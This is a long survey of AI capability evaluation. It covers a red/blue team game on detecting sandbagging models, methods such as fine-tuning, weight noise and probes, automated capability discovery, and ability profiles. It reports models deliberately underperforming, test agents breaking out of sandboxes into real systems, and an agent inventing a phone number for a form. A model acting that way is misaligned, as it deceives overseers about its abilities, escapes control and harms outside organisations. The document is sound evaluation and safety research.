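Without training, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and falsely accused all three honest models. It was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. With training, it again caught one of the two sandbaggers and falsely accused two of the three honest models. Both times, most of the models it accused were honest. The samples are tiny, and the rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, so the results don't give reliable detection or false alarm rates.

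The blue team relied heavily on reading the models' answers, and Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated. By comparison, honest models looked more suspicious. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on the science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which seemed strange for a model of its apparent size but was normal for its actual, smaller size.

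The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. The honest models in that game had no odd habits. At least one sandbagger had learned from the answers of a model told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Sandbagging that comes from following an instruction therefore seems easier to detect than careful imitation of a weaker model.

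### How well the countermeasures work

Training on correct answers worked best. The blue team trained each model on a single correct solution from a test and measured how much its score on that test rose. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The hidden trigger had raised the score by only 13 points, so some of the gain probably had nothing to do with sandbagging.

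Training can also raise the scores of honest models. Baobab was honest, but it gained 10 points on the science questions and the blue team kept accusing it of deliberately underperforming. On noughts and crosses, almost every model learned to win nearly every game, because the opponent always played the same way and copying the moves in the example was enough. The blue team also picked the stage of training at which each model's score had risen most, which makes some gains look larger by chance.

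These results mean that removing sandbagging is easier than proving it. If giving the model one correct solution raises the imagined chemistry score from 20% to 55%, the tester knows that 20% was too low but can't tell whether the model had been sandbagging or had needed an example. The reason may not matter for estimating capability, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust the model.

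Consistency checks across related tasks test whether abilities that should appear together do so. After training on a single science solution, Cedar gained 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses, which made the blue team more suspicious that it was sandbagging. But a comparison model that wasn't sandbagging gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on a programming solution, so a gain on another task doesn't prove sandbagging. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, showed almost no such transfer, so a model that hides one dangerous skill could pass this check.

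Another method adds random noise to the model's weights. Noise usually makes an honest model worse, but it may disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model fail. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the best noisy version scored 1.09 times as high as the original on average, compared with 1.04 times on other tasks. On the chemistry test, a factor of 1.09 would raise the score from 20% to about 22%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that were only following an instruction to underperform, so it may detect cruder sandbagging.

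Testers can also use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and they were arguably the best method available before the team could train the models, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Double negatives triggered false alarms in Baobab, which was honest, and the probes failed on Oak. Maple also looked deceptive until the researchers compared it with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

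Realistic tests are meant to keep a model from detecting when to sandbag. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to an automated tool for auditing models, includes measures to make its scenarios more realistic. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" builds tests from recent real conversations, with steps to protect users' privacy. OpenAI reports that models don't seem able to tell these tests from real use. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 mistook real users' messages for tests about 5.38% of the time, close to the rate in the simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that the rate in traditional tests didn't match the rate in real use.

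This approach is better suited to measuring propensities than capabilities. Ordinary conversations rarely require a model's best work in chemistry or hacking, and a hard question about a dangerous subject may itself signal to the model that it is being tested.

### Whether sandbagging undermines capability testing

Sandbagging would be a serious problem if models could do it undetected, because developers use low scores on dangerous tasks to justify lighter safeguards. A team of specialists spent 160 person-hours examining the five models and declared Cedar the only one fit for release, which shows that undetected sandbagging is possible in principle. A real sandbagger might be harder to expose than Cedar, because it could perform well whenever it suspected that it was in training and go back to failing afterwards.

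But the game was unusually hard for the blue team in two ways. The red team trained the sandbagging directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason in writing about when and how to fail, which might have revealed the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they can't strongly assure it. The rules also prevented the blue team from comparing each model with the one the red team had started from. A developer normally has earlier versions of its own model and would notice if a skill suddenly disappeared.

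Comparison with past models also has limits. If the previous model scored 55% on the chemistry test, a larger successor that scored 20% would prompt an investigation, but one that scored 56% when it could reach 80% might not. The comparison helps only if the earlier model wasn't sandbagging too, and it can raise false alarms, as when the blue team expected too much of Yew because of its apparent size.

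Fine-tuning is the stronger protection when testers can write correct answers. If the imagined model still scores about 20% after training on good solutions from the same test, with its safeguards off and suitable tools available, it most likely lacks the ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task itself to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

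The protection is weakest for open-ended work such as research, where testers may be unable to write a good example answer. They could reward good results instead, but they would need a reliable way to judge them, and they would have nothing to reward if the model failed every time. Training on easier tasks may not help, since Oak's hacking skill stayed hidden when the blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming.

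## Searching for capabilities nobody has listed

A benchmark only gives results for the tasks on it. Two models that solve the same HumanEval problems get the same score, even if one can also steer a robot. A bigger benchmark has the same limit, because its designers can only include abilities they have thought of and know how to score. Scores on listed tasks can help predict success on an unlisted one, but somebody still has to think of that task. The form of the test also matters, because a model that can guess who wrote a text may never show this if testers only ask it exam questions.

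Finding capabilities nobody has listed requires open-ended testing, in which testers make up new tasks as they go instead of working from a fixed list. People do this whenever they play with a new model, and researchers can now have other models do it.

### Free exploration

The simplest way to search is to let many people try whatever they like. Suppose one person in 100,000 would think of trying a particular task. A team of 100 testers has only a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a million users almost certainly include several. But a model usually reaches a million people only after release, when it is too late to hold it back.

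GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots came to light when people experimented with the model after its release. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 and promoted its ability to operate a computer, with examples that included 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the model's jump in spatial reasoning led people to wonder whether it could control robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five attempts, it produced an impressive copy. Other people showed Astra slicing cucumbers, solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation and driving a car in a parking lot.

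Each demonstration shows that Astra could do the task at least once, but not how often it failed, since people rarely post their failures. Short videos can also hide how slow it was. Williams reports that Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. It is unclear whether OpenAI anticipated the skill, because its robotics staff may have tried this before the release.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test of the skill. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, which is far from the writing and coding that people normally use these models for. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting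 and layouts.

| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 71.0 | 61 |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 57.5 | 43 |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 53.7 | 41 |

The average hides very uneven skills. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes, or 44%. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. The results apply only to a simulated robot after some practice, so they don't show how well Astra would control a real one.

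### Expert red teams

A red team is a group that deliberately looks for ways in which a system can fail or do harm. Its members usually know the subject well, so they can recognise an important result. If a model suggests an unusual step in a chemical process, most users can't tell whether it would work, but a chemist can. Experts can also start from a possible harm, work out which skills it would take, and test whether the model can combine them.

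They are also more likely to try several ways of connecting a model to a task. In July 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that models' success at controlling robots depended heavily on the control method. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. A benchmark with only one control method would not have shown this difference.

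The team concluded that the models of the time couldn't control humanoids without such a controller. Four months later, Artificial Analysis described its models as controlling the humanoid directly. The two groups ran different tests, so better models may not explain the whole change, but a red team's finding that models can't do something can quickly go out of date.

Red teams tend to find the kinds of danger they look for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that outside testers often find things a developer's own red team misses because it concentrates on known threats. A team hired to study cyberattacks has little reason to try protein design. Expert time is also expensive, so a red team can follow only a few leads.

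### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. Earlier automated red teaming also used models to write tests, but mostly for a fixed purpose, such as finding new ways past a model's safeguards. Here the purpose is to find new kinds of task:

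1. The researchers start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist sees a random sample from the archive and proposes a new task family, which is a group of tasks that test the same ability. It writes the instructions and the scoring rule as Python code. If a program can't check the answers, the rule passes them to a GPT-4o judge.
3. The scientist looks for mistakes in its proposal, sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts the difficulty.
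4. A text encoder finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the proposal unless it judges it "interestingly new" compared with them.
5. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. The archive lists those it consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failure modes.

The program then returns to the second step. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, code, legal texts and creative writing. Over the whole run, 27% of proposals passed the novelty filter. About 20% were still passing at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks, though estimating how many remained is a separate statistical question.

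Some results surprised Lu and colleagues. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The researchers couldn't find this version online, so the model probably hadn't memorised the answer. Yet it failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence and continued a simple pattern of symbols incorrectly.

One model can also use the method to explore another. When GPT-4o tested Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, it found 1,395 new tasks. On one logic puzzle, Llama kept repeating the same two contradictory deductions until it ran out of tokens. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and this version of Llama came out in July 2024, so the data couldn't have included information about its weaknesses.

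All of these tasks were single exchanges in text, so the search could not have found Astra's skill with robots, however many rounds it ran. Lu and colleagues recommend using the search alongside existing safety and capability tests.

### Choosing the most informative test

Automated Capability Discovery favours tasks that look new. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, instead choose each test by how much its result would teach them, an approach known as active learning. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 skills, such as solving linear equations, and write 8,529 problems with solutions. Their method then estimates a model's score on every skill while testing only some of them:

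1. A text encoder turns the description of each skill into a point on a map, so that similar skills lie close together.
2. The program measures the model's scores on two randomly chosen skills.
3. A statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the scores on all the other skills and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that neighbouring skills have similar scores.
4. The program tests the most informative skill, updates the predictions and repeats the process.

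The gain comes from the correlation between skills. If scores on two skills have correlation ρ, measuring one exactly leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in the other unexplained. Suppose scores on linear equations have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on factoring and 0.2 with scores on spatial puzzles. After testing linear equations, 19% of the variance remains for factoring and 96% for spatial puzzles, so spatial puzzles are the better choice for the next test.

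To pick the most informative skill, the program can choose either the one with the most uncertain prediction or the one whose result would most reduce the average uncertainty across all skills. When Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules on the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, prediction errors fell at a similar rate, but the second rule reduced uncertainty faster.

Because the second rule aims to reduce average uncertainty, it can be slow to find surprises. Testing a skill far from all the others on the map gives the program little information about them, so the rule tends to leave that skill until late, even though the model could well have an unexpected ability there. The assumption that neighbouring skills have similar scores can also fail. GPT-4o could handle 17 logical clues but not three sums in a row, a difference that a smooth map would not predict. For testers who want to know what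 a model is best at, Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different rule that favours skills with a high predicted score or high uncertainty.

The list of 78 skills was also fixed in these experiments, so the method could find an unexpected score on a listed skill but could not discover an unlisted one. The researchers plan to let the program add skills as it runs.

### Evolving models and tasks together

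AC/DC, a method from the company Sakana AI, changes the models as well as the tasks (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*). It starts with at least three fine-tuned versions of the same model. It repeatedly merges pairs by averaging the changes that fine-tuning made to their weights, then adds some random variation. It keeps models that do well on tasks where better models fail. Every so often, a larger "scientist" model writes new tasks, making them harder if most of the current models pass and easier if most fail.

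Dai and colleagues counted a benchmark question as solved if any model in a group answered it correctly. Groups of eight evolved models beat a single, larger model by 10.2% on average across four model families. But they beat an ordinary model of their own size by only 2.0% when it had eight attempts. Most of the 10.2% gain therefore came from having eight attempts rather than from the evolved models' variety.

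AC/DC can't show what a particular product can do, because it doesn't test one fixed model. It is more relevant to models with public weights, because it gives some idea of which abilities other people could produce by cheaply recombining those models. Its filters also remove any new task that no current model can solve. This removes impossible or broken tasks, but also genuine ones that are slightly too hard for the current models. A forecaster would want to keep those genuine tasks and try them on the next model.

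### Searching for harmful behaviour

AutoElicit searches for harm caused by computer-use agents, which operate a computer on a user's behalf. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe action that departs from what the user wanted, even though nobody gave a harmful instruction or tampered with the agent's environment. "Unintended" here means unintended by the user, not by the designers. The definition excludes slips such as clicking the wrong button.

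The search has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during an ordinary computer task, then slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. In the second, an agent carries out the new instruction. The program checks what happened and, if no harm occurred, rewords the instruction again while keeping its wording harmless and realistic. Because running an agent is expensive, the first stage also discards unpromising ideas.

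In one case, an agent asked to set up an account with limited privileges switched on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. Starting from 361 reworded instructions, AutoElicit got Claude 4.5 Haiku to behave harmfully in up to 72.5% of cases involving the operating system and up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. These figures greatly overstate how often the agent would cause harm in normal use, because the program kept rewording instructions until one led to harm. Human reviewers confirmed 117 of the successful instructions, and these also caused harm with a broad range of other agents.

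AutoElicit mainly measures propensity, since such an agent can easily change a login setting. It is still useful for finding capabilities, because it could expose a harmful sequence of actions nobody had thought to test.

### Long tasks in the real world

Automated search works best with short tasks that are easy to grade. In open-world evaluations, researchers instead give an agent a few long, messy tasks and study closely what it does. Kapoor and colleagues write that the agent typically works with real services or users on a task that would take a person days or weeks, and that people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An evaluation can qualify without all of these features. Kapoor and colleagues include, for example, an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler in a closed environment, at a cost of about $20,000.

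For their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention by the researchers, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for writing the app and 97.5% was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

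The researchers had chosen the task in advance, so publishing an app was not an unlisted capability. Reading the record of the run revealed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form and had changed how it worked to use fewer tokens, though nobody had asked it to. An automatic test that only checked whether the app was in the store would have missed both.

With only one run, a researcher can also remove obstacles by hand, such as a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. By the 95% standard used earlier for failures, the true success rate could be as low as 5%. The results are also hard to reproduce, because websites change and an agent that repeats the test next year may find somebody else's solution online.

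Reading the records is a bottleneck too. They can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers use automatic tools that may miss something important. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the records so other people can search them, and documenting every human intervention so readers can tell what the agent did on its own.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers can also look for signs of new abilities inside a model. They give an old and a new version the same inputs, then look for patterns of internal activity that appear only in the new one. If one of these patterns is strong when the model processes protein structures, for example, researchers would have reason to test it on protein design, even if nobody had planned to.

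Such a pattern is only a lead, because a model may have learned to recognise a subject without being able to do anything useful with it. The comparison can also miss new abilities that come from old patterns working together differently, and it won't reveal abilities that both versions already had.

### Shared blind spots and generous grading

Automated search is limited to tasks the scientist model can come up with, and that model may accept wrong answers on topics where it makes mistakes itself. These problems should be worst when the same model is both the scientist and the model being tested, as GPT-4o was.

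Lu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's work with a large survey, whose participants judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. GPT-4o's judgments of whether answers were right matched the participants' judgments with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A judge would get this score if 86% of the answers it accepted were correct and it accepted 86% of all the correct answers. GPT-4o was slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult, the ones most likely to reveal an impressive new ability.

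Two examples that the paper presents as surprising suggest that human checks can also miss errors. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square with 4-unit sides under a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view gives the total height as 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high and then gave its total height as 5. The paper treats this as a success, though the task and the answer are both self-contradictory.

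The other example is a supposed failure. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. A simple program that followed these steps in order would do the same, because by the last step "dog" has become "Dog".

Despite such cases, automatic checking can work well where answers are clear-cut. Afkanpour and colleagues had o4-mini check its own solutions to the maths problems, then checked 180 of them by hand:

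| | Solution was correct | Solution was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini accepted it** | 158 | 1 |
| **o4-mini rejected it** | 14 | 7 |

The model caught seven of the eight wrong solutions but also rejected 14 problems with correct solutions, so it was too strict. If those 14 tended to be the harder problems, the remaining test would be too easy. The researchers also found that many problems for the same skill resembled one another. o4-mini wrote the reference solutions, so a stronger subject model could lose marks for correcting o4-mini's mistakes.

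The most useful evidence about blind spots comes from changing the scientist. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. These covered most of the areas that GPT-4o had explored as the scientist. They also covered areas it had missed, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation, which shows that GPT-4o had blind spots in that role. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks, so running the same scientist for longer may not remove its blind spots.

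One reply to the objection is that a scientist model doesn't have to understand a weakness to find it. GPT-4o found tasks that it failed itself, and recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Both groups of researchers also suggest using several different scientist models, and Afkanpour and colleagues add that statistical methods can combine the models' judgements while allowing for differences in their reliability. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same internet text probably share some.

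Generous grading is easier to fix than missed skills. If a program reports a new skill, a tester can run the task again and have an expert check the answer. A missed skill leaves nothing to check, so the better protection is to use search methods with different blind spots. For example, the robot demonstrations came from people following a hunch, and the humanoid test measured where the dishes ended up, without relying on another model to judge the attempt.

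### Keeping the search contained

Open-ended tests of dangerous skills can do damage, because the testers don't yet know what the model can do and often switch off its safeguards to find out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), the incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs.

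Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real system in January 2026. The company had missed it because its first search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

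All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. METR has agreed to investigate independently, and Anthropic is giving it access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

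Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it. Before each series of tests, testers should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't. Developers should also check their partners' environments this way, since one partner's mistake led to all four incidents. Lu and colleagues took a similar precaution with much less dangerous tasks. They ran the code written by their scientist model inside containers that blocked unauthorised network access and restricted access to the host computer's files.

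Even a correctly configured environment may not contain a model. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. Testers therefore need a way to detect and stop an escape, and they should plan for a model that is better at hacking than any they have tested before. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, strengthened its test environments and tightened its controls on training.

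Some tests can't be fully isolated, because the agent needs the internet to do the task. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately been given internet access. Open-world evaluations carry the same risk. Testers can reduce it by restricting which sites and accounts the agent can use, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend a trial run and live monitoring.

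## Measuring breadth and building ability profiles

Searching for new capabilities covers only the tasks that a person or a model proposes. Teachers have a similar problem, since no exam can include every equation a pupil might meet. They estimate the pupil's ability from a few questions and use that estimate to predict how the pupil would do on others. If testers could measure a system's underlying abilities in this way, and knew how much of each ability a new task requires, they could predict whether the system would succeed at the task before anyone ran it.

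### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams. Its standard formula, which appeared in the first section, gives the probability P that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a, the task's discrimination, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder.

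For a system with ability θ = 2, the formula gives:

| Difficulty b | Success if a = 1 | Success if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |

The tester can also solve the formula for ability, which gives θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a. Suppose a = 1 and a system solves 73 of 100 tasks at difficulty 1. Its estimated ability is about 2, so the tester can predict a 12% success rate at difficulty 4 without running any tasks that hard. The prediction depends only on the gap between θ and b, so the tester can't interpret an ability of 2 without knowing the difficulty of some tasks.

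Researchers normally estimate a question's difficulty, b, from the results of many systems, and a question counts as difficult if most of them fail it. They can then predict how a system will do on a question that other systems have tried. The method is weak for new tasks because a question that no system has tried has no difficulty estimate yet. The estimates also depend on which systems and benchmarks the researchers included.

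### Generality

An average score doesn't show how a system's successes are distributed. Imagine a test with ten tasks at each of four levels of difficulty:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 40 |
| **System B** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 40 |

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that separates these two systems. A system scores high if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. The tester plots the system's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve measures capability, and generality is higher when the curve falls more abruptly.

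On a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 4, the area under each system's curve is 2. System A's curve drops from 100% to zero at difficulty 2, so the drop has no spread. System B's curve stays at 50% until it drops to zero at difficulty 4. Half of its fall from 100% therefore happens at 0 and half at 4, which gives a standard deviation of 2. Generality is the inverse of this spread, so it is infinite for system A and 0.5 for system B.

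Generality determines how much a tester can infer from a sample of tasks, and proposals in 2021 urged NIST to assess it. If a system is highly general, a tester who knows a new task's difficulty can predict whether the system will solve it. Difficulty doesn't help predict the results of a much less general system, which will solve some very hard tasks. GPT-4o looked more like the second kind of system, because it solved a hard logic puzzle but failed at simple arithmetic.

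How consistent a system's performance looks depends on whether the tester ranks tasks by their difficulty for people or for machines. A system might solve every task that is easy for a machine and fail every task that is hard for one, yet its successes and failures can look scattered when the tasks are ranked by how hard people find them.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, deal with the missing difficulty by rating the task itself. Their method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels:

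1. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions at every level.
2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings.
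3. The tester runs a system on these questions and plots its success rate against the demand on each scale. Each of the 18 curves yields one ability level, and together the levels form the system's ability profile.
4. To predict the result on a new task, the tester has the task rated and compares its demands with the profile. A small program trained on the ratings and the system's past results, which the researchers call an assessor, makes better predictions than a direct comparison.

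Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail, because the task requires a 4 on the second ability and the system has only a 2. Comparing averages would suggest that it should succeed, since its mean ability is 2.25 and the mean demand is only 1.25. The profile also shows that either the system's second ability or the task's second demand would have to change for the system to succeed.

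The last two scales separate real difficulty from features that only make a test look harder or easier. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, as in the earlier 20-step example, but it requires no better arithmetic. A familiar question can be easy because the system has memorised it. The researchers also rate separately how hard an answer is to guess, because guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice questions.

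Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. A model's level on the knowledge scales depended largely on its size. Models that reason at length before answering did better on logic and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. The ratings also revealed problems of construct validity in many benchmarks, which had too few questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure or also required other abilities.

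The researchers compared their assessors with two kinds of program that don't use the ratings. One predicts success from a numerical summary of the question's text, and the other is a language model fine-tuned to make the prediction. The assessors gave better estimates on questions like those they had been trained on, and their advantage was clearest on new tasks and new benchmarks. We would expect this if the ratings measure something general. A high demand for logical reasoning means the same in law and chemistry, whereas knowing that a model does badly on long legal questions is little help in predicting how it will do on chemistry questions.

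The result is still only a comparison with programs that work from the text, which tend to do badly on unfamiliar material, so beating them there is a modest achievement. The new benchmarks were also sets of questions for language models, so they are much closer to the training data than a task like steering a robot would be.

In later work, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds, and to identify when other signs of reliability can be trusted. A company could use this estimate to decide when to send a question to a stronger model or to a person. Building a profile also now takes fewer questions, since Zhou and colleagues got consistent results from a small sample of theirs after removing most of those with redundant demands.

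### How certain the estimates are

An ability profile is only as reliable as the test results behind it, and testers often misstate how uncertain those results are. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark might have included.

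Suppose a model always solves the same 70 questions in a benchmark of 100. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalised accuracy is also about 70%, but with a margin of error of 9 points either way, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 100 questions. Now suppose a second model always solves 75 of the questions, including 15 that the first model fails, but fails 10 that the first model solves. The second model is certainly better on this benchmark, but the difference could easily be due to the choice of questions.

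The publication recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version uses the item response formula with a = 1 and treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population. Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower margins of error. The approach requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the tester can partly check. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrow margins may be misleading.

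The statistical models also separate failures due to differences between questions from failures due to inconsistent answers to the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about tables and one that asked whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, questions differed more from one another, and each language model was more consistent on a given question. On the arguments, more of the variation came from a language model getting the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

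NIST also found that question writers' difficulty ratings for science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models. Different questions may be hard for people and models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, testers should be wary of using human difficulty ratings to measure generality. Generalised accuracy extends only to similar questions, so a narrow margin of error on science questions doesn't make a prediction about an unfamiliar task more reliable.

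### One number or many

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that item response theory puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so researchers can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on. This lets them compare a new model with an old one even if the two have few benchmarks in common.

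Differences between leading models' scores are often small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 (interval 151.3 to 155.1) and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2). These intervals overlap, so they don't settle which model is better. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version of the index that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and can compare two models directly.

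A single number works well when a system's skills rise and fall together, as they largely have among language models. The forecasting method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, for example, works because a few numbers capture most of the variation between public models' benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) relied on the same pattern. Some of its methods forecast one overall score, then use it to predict agents' scores on particular benchmarks.

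But the pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress. Most sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, but an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, continued along a straight line. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A tester who knew only a model's overall score would have overestimated its performance on WeirdML V2.

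A single number is therefore useful for ranking models and tracking general progress. A profile is more informative about whether a system can do a particular task, as the task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) illustrates.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that doesn't require a list of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in AI harness the intelligence of a model trained to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict text they have not seen.

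Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A value of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.7), or about 50%. At 0.9, that probability is about 41%. Perplexity is e raised to this average, so a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

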